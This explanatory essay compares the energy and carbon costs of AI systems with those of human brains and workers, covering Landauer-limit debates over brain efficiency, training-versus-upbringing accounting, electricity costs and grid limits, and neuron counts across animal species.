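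"The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans" bases its estimate for a human writer on the average emissions of a US resident, about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes, during which the writer emits about 1,400 grams. For a resident of India, who emits 1.9 tonnes a year, the figure is about 180 grams. For ChatGPT, the paper adds an informal online estimate of 0.38 grams per query to 1.84 grams per query for training, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and spreading the training emissions over 300 million queries.

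Those figures give smaller ratios than the paper reports. Dividing 1,400 grams by ChatGPT's 2.2 grams gives about 640, compared with the published 1,100. This would make sense if an average query produced more than a page.

The emissions attributed to the writer cover everything the person consumes, including driving, heating and flights, and most of these would continue if an AI wrote the page. By the same method, Tomlinson and colleagues attribute about 30 grams to an American who spends a minute writing a prompt and waiting for the reply, but they leave this out of the headline ratios. Including it would cut the AI's advantage from 640 times to about 43. Counting the time spent checking and rewriting the AI's text would cut it further, but they excluded revision because both kinds of writing need it.

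The paper's comparison with the writer's computer is more convincing, because a writer who finishes sooner can switch the computer off, whereas the rest of a person's footprint hardly changes. A laptop running for the time it takes to write a page emits about 27 grams, 12 times as much as the ChatGPT query.

The illustration estimate depends on weaker inputs. Tomlinson and colleagues divided the average price of a commercial illustration, $200, by an illustrator's hourly rate, $62.50, to get 3.2 hours of work per illustration. For the image generator Midjourney, they relied on a loose remark by its chief executive about how much computing an image needs, and assumed that an Nvidia A100 runs at its peak speed, which chips seldom reach.

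According to UC Irvine (2023), Tomlinson said that AI compares well with a human collaborator, but "if you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck." He argued that the collaborator is the right comparison because AI does a collaborator's job. That is reasonable for a page that someone would otherwise have written, but much AI text would never have been written by hand. VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* reported that the paper set off a debate among AI researchers about how to account for such interactions between technology, society and climate.

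*MADP* (2026), a study of AI that processes invoices, counts office energy for the human side instead. It assumes each worker has 10 square metres of office using 160 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year. Over 220 working days, that is 7.3 kilowatt-hours a day, three times what the worker's body uses. It also attributes 3.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent a day to each worker for commuting, heating and equipment. By its figures, an AI query emits about 0.2 grams, so one worker's day emits as much as roughly 15,600 queries. But the system still needs a person to check results, and that person still has to travel to a heated office, so the saving is real only if the company needs less office space or fewer commutes.

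Unlike prose, a computer program uses energy every time it runs. Models of the GPT-4o generation tended to write code that ran less efficiently than code written by experienced programmers. If a program runs millions of times, the extra energy it uses can exceed the energy used to write it.

None of these comparisons holds quality constant. If the page from the machine is worse, the energy per page describes two different products.

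### Accuracy per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tried to include quality in the measure. They divided the share of questions a model answers correctly by the average power the chip draws while answering. They tested more than 20 models, all small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation, on about a million chat and reasoning questions. For open-ended chat, an answer counted as correct if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a much larger model's.

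Intelligence per watt, which is accuracy divided by power, rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1, as the share of questions answered well rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, and better chips contributed a factor of 1.7. Accuracy divided by energy rose 18-fold. This gain is larger because newer chips also finish sooner, which a measure based on power doesn't capture.

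Whether a person or a chip ranks as more efficient can depend on whether accuracy is divided by power or by energy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person answers 80% of a set of questions correctly at 20 watts and takes five minutes over each, while a chip answers 60% correctly at 100 watts and takes ten seconds. The person scores about seven times as high per watt, but the chip scores between four and five times as high per joule.

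Both versions also give high scores to machines that do almost nothing. One of the tests offers ten choices per question, so random guessing gets 10% right. A circuit that guessed using a thousandth of a watt would score 100 per watt, 2,500 times as high as the person in the example. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so on the same questions, higher accuracy could multiply the score by at most another 1.4. The ratio works for its original purpose of tracking how well small models run on similar hardware, but it isn't a general measure of intelligence.

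The main finding, that small models can handle 88.7% of questions, also depends on picking the best small model for each question; the best single model handled 71.4%. Most of the tests ran one question at a time and counted only the accelerator's power. Even then, personal hardware scored at least 1.4 times lower than data-centre chips running the same model. Batching in the data centre would widen that gap.

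### Raising a person and training a model

All the figures for people so far assume an educated adult. Altman's remark about the energy it takes to train a human was a fair reply to critics who leave out a person's upbringing. *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, a TechRadar column (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), describes the remark as equating human intelligence with machine intelligence. The practical objection to his comparison is that a child would eat much the same food without going to school. People also raise children for their own sake, whereas a company trains a model only to use it.

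Olin-Ammentorp calculates the energy anyway, using the whole body's 100 watts because the senses and muscles take part in learning. Over 25 years, that adds up to about 22 megawatt-hours, which he equates with the energy used to train a model with 10 billion weights.

Larger models have taken much more energy to train. Tomlinson and colleagues give 433 megawatt-hours for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, and 1,287 for GPT-3, equal to about 20 and 59 upbringings. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took 30.8 million hours of computing on H100 chips. At the chip's full power of 700 watts, that is about 22 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 1,000 upbringings. Companies rarely publish such figures for their leading models.

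The ratios shrink if the count for a person includes more than food. At the rate Tomlinson and colleagues use, an American would emit 375 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 25 years. Training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes and training BLOOM emitted 50.5, so by this method, raising one American emits about seven times as much as training BLOOM. Anyone who counts a person's total emissions to show that AI emits less per page than a human writer should also count them when comparing training a model with raising a person.

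A company trains a model once and runs copies of it for everyone, so the training energy is spread across all the model's answers. Suppose a model took 48 gigawatt-hours to train and then answered a billion messages a day for a year, roughly the volume OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in late 2024. Training would add 0.13 watt-hours to each message, about half as much as the median Gemini prompt uses. If a newer model replaced it after three months, training would add 0.53 watt-hours per message. Failed runs and experiments would add more. GPT-3's training run used much less energy, but it adds 4.3 watt-hours per query when spread over the 300 million queries that Tomlinson and colleagues assumed.

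People can't spread the energy used in their upbringing this way, because each person has to learn separately. Over a 40-year career of 220 eight-hour days a year, the 22 megawatt-hours used in an upbringing add about 310 watt-hours to every working hour, three times what the body uses during that hour. On this measure, a model's advantage over people grows with use, from none when it is rarely used to large when it is heavily used.

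Some people argue that training a model shouldn't be compared with one human lifetime, because a model starts from random weights while a baby inherits a brain that evolution has shaped for hundreds of millions of years. If the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived averaged 30 years at 100 watts, they used about 2.6 million terawatt-hours, or about 4,700 times what all the world's data centres are expected to use in 2026. Divided among the 8 billion people alive today, that is 330 megawatt-hours each, somewhat less than BLOOM's training run used. This estimate leaves out every earlier species.

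Evolution did not supply the equivalent of trained weights. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while the synapses could store at least 59 terabytes, nearly 80,000 times as much. Genes can specify the brain's layout, instincts and learning rules, but not most of what an adult knows. The closest counterpart to evolution in AI is the decades of research that produced today's network designs and training methods, and energy figures for training runs don't include that research.

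The energy that went into evolution has also already been used, so it doesn't affect how much energy it takes to raise the next child or train the next model. Anyone who counts it toward a person's total would have to count it toward a language model's as well, because language models learn from text that people wrote.

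## How close the brain is to physical limits, and what that implies for AI

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information, and researchers have compared both chips and brains with it. Their estimates for the brain range from almost exactly the minimum to a billion times above it. Some writers have used one estimate or another to draw large conclusions about AI, such as that machines far more capable than people would need more electricity than the world has, or that progress will slow once machines match the brain.

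### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out why erasing information must release heat. A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit puts the cell in the same known state whichever one it held before, so the number of states it could be in falls from two to one. This lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are possible, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, they gain it as heat of at least kT ln 2. For a brain at 310 kelvin (37°C):

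1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit

The Landauer limit is about 0.0185 electronvolts (eV) per bit erased, where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by moving across one volt. At this limit, 20 watts could erase 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives a higher maximum, 1.6 × 10^22, because it uses a value for the limit that is less than half the standard one.

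Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Flipping a bit erases nothing, because flipping it again restores the original. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only the sum discards about 8 bits, so the addition needs at least the minimum energy for erasing about 8 bits.

A working computer can't run at the limit. Heat keeps jostling the particles in a device and can knock a bit from one state to the other, so an energy barrier has to separate the two states. The chance that a jolt flips the bit over a barrier of energy E is about e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. At room temperature the chance is about 2% for a barrier of 0.1 eV and about 10^-17 for 1 eV. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* gives 10^-25 for 1 eV, or about two errors a month in a large chip, but by this formula that error rate requires a barrier of about 1.5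 eV.

A device can approach the limit only by erasing a bit very slowly, because moving charge quickly through a resistance wastes more energy than moving it slowly.

The transistors in today's most advanced chips use 30 to 50 attojoules per switch, which is 10,000 to 17,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature. Whole calculations are much further from that limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), a study of how far the standard transistor technology can improve, puts a 16-bit floating-point operation at about 150 femtojoules, or some 50 million times the limit for one bit. But a multiplication that discards its two 16-bit inputs erases up to 32 bits, and the operation uses only 1.6 million times the minimum energy for 32 erasures.

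### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that a machine of its size could do. He starts with wires, treating each as a row of tiny elements that receive a bit and pass it on. He makes each element one nanometre long because that is about the wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. If every element uses 1 eV, moving a bit one millimetre takes on the order of 100 femtojoules. With 0.1 eV per element and heavy error correction, it takes about 10 femtojoules. Real chips use roughly 22 to 45 femtojoules, which Cannell took as strong support for his model because it falls within this range.

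Cannell then applies the model to the brain's fibres. At 10 bits per second along each stretch of wiring, he gets a minimum of about 1 watt for reliable signals and 0.1 watts for less reliable ones. The 1-watt figure implies a total length of about a million kilometres. That is plausible, since Lennie's figures of 19 billion cortical neurons with 100 millimetres of axon each give 1.9 million kilometres in the cortex alone. Levy and Calvert estimate that communication in the cortex uses 3.5 watts, which is 3.5 times Cannell's minimum for reliable signals and 35 times his minimum for less reliable ones.

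Cannell treats each spike arriving at a synapse as one analog multiplication, which the synapse performs by letting charged particles through a membrane. The number that cross varies randomly by about its square root, so a synapse needs at least 256 × 256, or about 65,000, particles to distinguish 256 levels (8-bit precision). Cannell uses 100,000, at a little under 0.1 eV each. He thinks the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second, which would require at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He notes that 100,000 is also close to estimates of how many ions actually cross the membrane when a synapse responds.

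Adding wires and synapses gives at most about 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts he assumes for the brain. At the low end of both ranges, the minimum is 0.2 watts, and the brain would use 50 times that.

The result depends heavily on assuming 8-bit precision. Measured synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits. Telling 26 levels apart takes about 700 particles, which would lower the minimum energy for synapses roughly a hundredfold. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the few precise ones use most of the energy and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well.

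He also checks the conclusion against graphics chips. A modern transistor uses a few hundred electronvolts per switch when about one would be enough, so he estimates that chips use 10 to 100 times more energy than their practical minimum. If a chip at 300 watts does about as much arithmetic as a brain at 10 watts, the brain must be close to the limit. This check depends on an estimate of the brain's operations per second, which is very uncertain.

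### The replies

In 2023 the forum user DaemonicSigil answered with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, which attacks each of Cannell's steps.

- **Reliability.** A tall barrier protects a bit, but a machine doesn't have to throw away the energy that holds the bit in place. It could recover most of it and release only kT ln 2 as heat, however reliable the bit. Michael Frank, a computer scientist whom Cannell cites, makes this point in the same paper.
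- **Analog multiplication.** By Cannell's method, one 8-bit analog multiplication takes about 6,000 eV. No law of physics requires analog signals, and a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, for a minimum of 0.32 eV.
- **Wires.** Moving a bit erases nothing, so it has no minimum energy. A hard drive coasting through space carries its data any distance for free.

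If each of the brain's 10^14 synaptic operations per second needed only 0.32 eV, its multiplications could run on about 5 microwatts. The brain actually uses 20 watts, about 4 million times as much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, had made a similar claim, which provoked Cannell, that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limit.

Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, including chips and brains, which turn the energy of every signal into heat. A reversible computer would avoid this by never erasing intermediate results and by recovering its signal energy. But it would be bulky or slow, and noise would build up because ordinary computers remove small errors by erasing information. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". This is a large concession, because future engineers might overcome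 the limits of one kind of engineering but not those of thermodynamics.

In the discussion below *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, another commenter asked how a synapse could be near any thermodynamic limit when, to pass on one spike, it releases some 10,000 molecules and then pumps thousands of ions back, with every step irreversible. Cannell answered that the synapse also stores a connection strength, multiplies by it, adjusts it and amplifies the signal. The commenter was not persuaded that these jobs needed so many molecules. Cannell's counting argument explains the number if a synapse must work at 8-bit analog precision, but the evidence for that precision is weak.

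### The argument over wires and the outcome of the prize

Much of the debate over the prize concerned the energy needed to send a bit along a wire. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, rejected the idea of a wire as a row of separate elements. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal crosses the wire so quickly that the voltage rises along its whole length at once. No part of the wire ever holds a different bit from its neighbour, so nothing copies or erases bits along the way.

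Ege Erdil, another participant, suggested testing Cannell's figure on a real cable, and a fellow commenter did the calculation for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable. When one watt goes in at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts come out and 906 become heat. Allowing for thermal noise, the cable can in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second. The heat is then about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than 1/150 of Cannell's lowest figure of 10.

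A cable is far thicker than the wires on a chip, so the example doesn't show how to build a better chip. Chip wires use tens of femtojoules per millimetre because they have a capacitance of roughly 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, and charging that to 0.7 volts takes ½CV², or about 49 femtojoules. The wire could carry a readable signal at a much lower voltage. At 0.07 volts it would use a hundredth of the energy, but ordinary transistors can't switch cleanly at that voltage. Cannell's model therefore gives about the right energy for today's chips, but that energy isn't a physical minimum.

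*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports prizes of $150 each to Byrnes, Erdil, DaemonicSigil and a user called spxtr, with part of the money coming from Cannell. The organiser, a self-described layman, rewarded new technical arguments and did not rule on who was right, but reported moving from "very sympathetic" to "much more skeptical" and thought the model of wires was probably invalid. The organiser found Cannell's points about trade-offs between speed, memory and energy more convincing.

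### What counts as a computation

Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, start from a neuron's output and get the opposite answer to Cannell's. They begin with a simple model in which a neuron adds up its inputs until its voltage has risen by 16 millivolts, then fires. Charging the membrane that far takes about 2.7 × 10^-13 joules. If each spike carries 6 bits, that is 4.5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, about 16 million times the limit. Including inhibitory signals and leaks raises the energy another hundredfold.

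Levy and colleagues then redefined computation as only what happens where a neuron's axon begins, when sodium channels there respond to the voltage and trigger a spike. They counted getting the signal from the synapses to that point as communication. About 5,000 inputs together raise the voltage by 16 millivolts, so each contributes about 3 microvolts, while random thermal noise in the membrane is about 4 microvolts. On this definition, the last few inputs before a spike use close to kT ln 2 per bit. Levy and colleagues proposed this mechanism on theoretical grounds and did not measure it in a neuron, but they show that the same cell can be a billion times above the limit or almost at it, depending on which steps count as computation.

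In the 2020 version of their work, Levy and Calvert again estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the ideal amount of energy. They nevertheless call this energy use optimal, because they consider how many bits per joule a neuron can deliver when communication also takes energy. A neuron that used less energy on computing would send less informative spikes down an axon that takes a lot of energy to operate.

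Estimating the cortex's computation by dividing its energy use by the Landauer limit can also amount to assuming that it operates at the limit. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts the energy of a spike at 23.28 picojoules, enough for 7.8 billion erasures at the limit, and suggests that the elementary operations could be protons hopping between charged sites inside ion channels. If all the energy the cortex uses for spikes went into such operations, it would perform about 1.2 × 10^21 a second, but no measurement shows that it does. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist noted that Landauer's original formula covers only a simple case and said he expected real neurons to be very far from the theoretical limit.

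The 79% efficiency figure comes from Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. They multiply their estimate of the brain's speed, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, by 128 bits per operation and by kT ln 2 to get 2.37 watts, then divide by the 3 watts they attribute to computing and communication. The 2.37 watts depends on every assumption behind their estimate of the brain's memory, including spike timing as fine as the Planck time. Without the nested groups of neurons in that estimate, the speed would fall about 900-fold and the efficiency to 0.09%.

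The power figure used to calculate the brain's efficiency is also doubtful. In their 2025 paper, Ma and Guo set aside about 9 watts of the brain's power for keeping the body warm. But nearly all the energy the brain uses eventually becomes heat, so warmth isn't a separate use. Against the brain's full 20 watts, the efficiency would be 12% rather than 79%. They also treat the 79% as a sign that their estimate of the brain's speed is reasonable, but this is circular because they calculated the 79% from that estimate.

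| Who | What counts as the computation | Energy used, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues, standard model | Bits in a neuron's output spikes | 10^7 to 10^9 |
| Levy and Calvert | A neuron's estimate from its inputs | about 10^8 |
| DaemonicSigil's minimum, applied to 20 W | 8-bit digital multiplications at synapses | about 4 × 10^6 |
| Cannell | Reliable wires and 8-bit analog synapses | about 10 |
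| Ma and Guo | 128-bit operations on spike-timing memory | 1.26 |
| Levy and colleagues, new definition | The last inputs before a spike | about 1 |

Measurements of the brain's energy use differ by less than a factor of two, so almost all of this spread comes from the definitions in the middle column. The same is true of chips. Ma and Guo put them a billion times above the limit using 64-bit arithmetic, while an H100 running at its peak 16-bit rate is only about 8 million times above it.

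### Would superintelligence need more energy than the world has?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that today's chips could never support a machine much smarter than people, because it would use too much power. They multiply four numbers:

power needed = power of one brain × inefficiency of chips × number of people to match × margin of superiority

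The estimate uses 12 watts for the brain and a margin of 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. On these assumptions, a machine would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts to beat one person, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, and 7.8 × 10^24 watts to beat all 8 billion people together, about 2% of the Sun's output.

Nearly all of this comes from the inefficiency of chips, which Stiefel and Coggan put at 2.7 × 10^13. The figure is based on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Stiefel and Coggan scaled this power up to a human brain and got 2.7 gigawatts, then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran that many times slower than real time. They state that 2.7 gigawatts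 is 9 × 10^8 times the brain's 12 watts, but the ratio is 2.25 × 10^8, so their final figure is about four times too high even by their own method.

This error matters much less than using a simulation as the measure. The supercomputer was imitating ion channels, which a machine doing a brain's work need not do. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection and allow that a less literal copy of the brain might save a factor of a thousand. But they insist that it would still have to carry out the same amount of computation, and they rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming. Their conclusion depends on that premise, and the only evidence they offer for it is the complexity of neurons.

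Hausfather's measurements of coding agents suggest a very different inefficiency factor. A typical task used 150 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 7.5 hours. If a programmer would have needed four hours, the agent used about twice as much energy as the programmer's brain. Even with an inefficiency factor of 1,000, the equation gives 36 kilowatts for a machine three times better than one person, about the power of 50 H100s.

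Matching all of humanity remains out of reach, because with 8 billion people and a factor of 1,000, the equation still gives a power requirement 240 times American generating capacity. But a machine would not need to duplicate every human brain to outdo people at science or strategy. Most people are occupied with other things, and much of each brain's activity goes to seeing, moving and looking after the body.

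### Capability without brain-like efficiency

Cannell draws a different conclusion from the brain's efficiency. He expects computers to match the brain only when chips are already close to their practical limits. That would leave little room for better hardware, so progress past human level should be gradual. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than the limit allows, AI that matched it would have two decades of hardware improvement ahead, and it might achieve that improvement much faster by designing its own successors.

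This requires more than an efficient brain. One of his readers said a human-level AI could improve quickly without better chips by improving its code, training for longer, or running on more of the existing chips. The same reader thought new kinds of chip would arrive too slowly to matter in a sudden takeoff, since designing and manufacturing them takes years. Another pointed to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was vastly more productive than most without using much more energy, which suggests that efficient hardware leaves a lot of room for better thinking.

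Cannell replied that evolution tuned the brain's learning methods over the same period as its cells, so software probably has little room to improve either. He called this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. One critic observed that his evidence about software came mostly from vision. Cannell also argued that buying more chips takes time and that returns fall as clusters grow, which counts more against a takeoff lasting days than against one lasting years.

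The reader who compared brains with birds and chips with aeroplanes objected more generally that efficiency is output divided by some input, so a machine can be inefficient with one input and very efficient with another. An aeroplane, for example, wastes energy but saves time. The reader also noted that a person can easily send another 200 watts through a graphics card or plug in a second one, but can't do either with a brain.

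Results from 2026 support this. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checks such proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An outside mathematician's computer checks, described in Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed it. Claude runs on digital accelerators, which by most estimates use much more energy per operation than the brain. Alpöge says, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*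 (2026), that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so the proof is evidence about an AI working with an expert. It still shows that machines did not need brain-like efficiency to do mathematics that had defeated people for 167 years.

A company could have afforded even a very energy-inefficient search for the solution to a famous math problem. A mathematician's brain uses about 7 megawatt-hours in 40 years, which would cost roughly $560 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A thousand times as much energy would cost about half a million dollars.

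The proof weakens Stiefel and Coggan's argument more than Cannell's. They argued that producing text was not evidence of human-level intelligence, and that reaching the highest human abilities would take about as much computation as a detailed brain simulation. Cannell expected large neural networks on ordinary graphics chips to reach human level once researchers knew how to train them. He also excluded recent human inventions, such as arithmetic with large numbers, from his claim that the brain is efficient. Advanced mathematics is a similar case, because natural selection did not optimise the brain for it. It is not yet known whether his forecast of gradual progress beyond human level is correct.

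### The hourly electricity bill

Byrnes thought energy efficiency mattered little for AI. He wrote that if a machine performed as well as a brain but used a thousand times as much power, its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, similarly questioned why it would matter if a machine used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as John von Neumann's brain, provided it was smarter than him and thought a thousand times faster.

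A machine drawing 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts draws 20 kilowatts, so it uses 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour.

| Power compared with a brain | Power | Electricity per hour at 8 cents/kWh | At 15 cents/kWh | H100s, bought for $30,000 each and used for 5 years, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $1.60 | $3.00 | about $20 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $16 | $30 | about $200 |

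The American federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and an experienced programmer might earn $60 or more. Byrnes is right by a wide margin about a machine that uses a thousand times the brain's power. At ten thousand times, the electricity costs $16 an hour, which is more than the minimum wage but less than the programmer's pay. Kokotajlo's machine also runs a thousand times faster, so it would draw about 200 megawatts and cost $16,000 an hour in electricity. It would do a thousand hours of thinking in that time, so each hour of thought would still cost $16.

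Electricity is the smaller part of the cost, as the last column shows. The roughly 29 H100s that draw 20 kilowatts cost about twelve times as much per hour as their electricity. With hardware included, a machine that draws 10,000 times the brain's power would cost more than most people earn, while one that draws 1,000 times the brain's power would be competitive with many people's wages.

Cannell reached a similar view of the costs. He estimated that his 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 brain-sized agents would use about 1 megawatt, or 1 kilowatt each. Power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year per agent, and renting data-centre GPUs about $20,000. When a reader argued that $2,000 was too little to make energy a real constraint, Cannell agreed that it probably wouldn't hold back early human-level AI. He expects energy to take a growing share of the cost later, as chips get cheaper or improve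 more slowly and so stay in use for longer.

The prices of current AI models put an upper limit on the energy they use for real work. Chandra and colleagues (2026) found in *TheoPhysEval* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, for under $3 each on average. A typical calculation would take a leading expert up to about a day. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, $3 buys 37.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, about 230 times what the expert's brain uses in eight hours. The real ratio must be much smaller unless OpenAI sells at a loss, because the price also has to cover the chips.

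### How many machines the grid could run

A low hourly electricity bill doesn't help a company that can't get a grid connection. Cannell pointed out that the world generates less than 5 terawatts of electricity. If all of it went to machines that drew 20 kilowatts each, the world could run about 250 million of them, or 25 million at 200 kilowatts each.

Data centres are likely to get much less electricity than that. The International Energy Agency expects them to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, double today's level, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). That would run at most 5.7 million 20-kilowatt machines around the clock, with nothing left for web services, storage or video. The agency says that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting growth, and that planned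 projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what their grids can support.

Five million tireless machines, each as good as a good researcher, would still be an enormous workforce for science, but far too few to replace the world's billions of workers. Energy efficiency therefore affects how many capable machines can run, and how soon, more than whether anyone can build one. A tenfold improvement in efficiency would let the same power supply run ten times as many machines.

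Efficiency matters even more in robots, which have to carry their own power. A robot can't run 20 kilowatts of computing on a battery for long, and Cannell gives this as one reason robotics lags behind other uses of AI. Byrnes replied that the computer could stay in a building and control the robot by radio, which works if the connection is fast and reliable enough.

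## Brain size and intelligence in animals and people

Mass is a poor guide to ability even among brains, which all use the same kinds of cell and so should be easier to compare by mass with each other than with a computer. The human brain weighs less than a third as much as an elephant's, and several whale species have brains four to six times as heavy as ours, according to *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), in which the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reviews the evidence. A cow's brain and a chimpanzee's both weigh about 400 grams.

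Neanderthals also had larger brains than modern humans. Castrillon, Epp and colleagues (2023), in *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition*, take this as a sign that a bigger brain alone doesn't produce complex thought. But nobody can test Neanderthals' intelligence, and they may have been about as intelligent as we are, which weakens the example.

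Crows provide better evidence because researchers can test them. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) trained 25 birds to take food from an opaque tube open at both ends, then swapped it for a transparent one. A bird passed a trial if it went round to an opening instead of pecking at the food through the wall. The ape and monkey scores used for comparison come from an earlier study of 36 species that used the same task.

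| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Bonobo | 341 | 95% |
| Gorilla | 490 | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus monkey | 89 | 80% |

The task measures only whether an animal can hold back an unhelpful movement, and other things affect the scores. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* (Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2018) found that cats could match the apes and crows, but did worse when the tube was smaller. Animals may also fail simply because they have never seen glass or clear plastic.

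Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) lists other signs of intelligence that researchers have found in parrots and crows, including making tools, working out causes and planning for future needs.

### Counting neurons

Researchers used to estimate the number of neurons in a brain by counting cells in thin slices and scaling up. This is slow and can give wrong estimates because cell density varies from place to place. In 2005, Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator.

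*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes how to count the neurons in a brain. The researchers cut the brain into its main parts and dissolve each one in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. They shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, stain them and count those in a small sample under a microscope. A second stain marks only the nuclei of neurons. If a thousandth of the liquid contains a million nuclei and half of them carry the second stain, the tissue had about 500 million neurons. The method gives results similar to those of careful counts in brain slices. It produced the figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain, which replaced the 100 billion that textbooks had repeated without a source.

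Applied to dozens of species, it showed that a gram of brain holds very different numbers of neurons in different groups of animals. Herculano-Houzel describes the relationship between brain mass M and number of neurons N with a power law:

- In rodents, M grows roughly as N^1.5. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons weighs 32 to 35 times as much, because the neurons themselves get larger.
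- In primates, M grows roughly in proportion to N. Ten times as many neurons make a brain 10 or 11 times as heavy.

Under the scaling rule for rodent brains, a 1.5-kilogram brain would have only 12 billion neurons, and one with 86 billion would weigh about 30 kilograms. The human brain has about as many neurons as the rule for primates predicts for its size. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) therefore calls it a scaled-up primate brain, unusual in its number of neurons but not in its design.

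According to *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), the brains of parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Most of these neurons are small and connect only to their neighbours, while a few large ones make the long connections. Parrots and crows also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain, the part that includes the bird's equivalent of the cerebral cortex. A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and a macaque monkey's is the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain.

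| Animal | Brain mass (g) | Neurons (billions) | Neurons per gram (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara (a large rodent) | 80 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Rhesus monkey | 80 | 6.4 | 80 |
| Raven | 15 | 2.2 | 150 |
| Human | 1,400 | 86 | 61 |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 257 | 56 |

### The elephant's brain

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person and almost as many per gram of brain, so neither number explains why people reason better. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found a possible explanation by counting the neurons in different parts of an elephant's brain separately.

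| Part of the brain | Elephant, mass (g) | Elephant, neurons (billions) | Human, neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 2,848 | 5.6 | 16.3 |
| Cerebellum | 1,172 | 250.7 | 69 |
| Rest of the brain | 565 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

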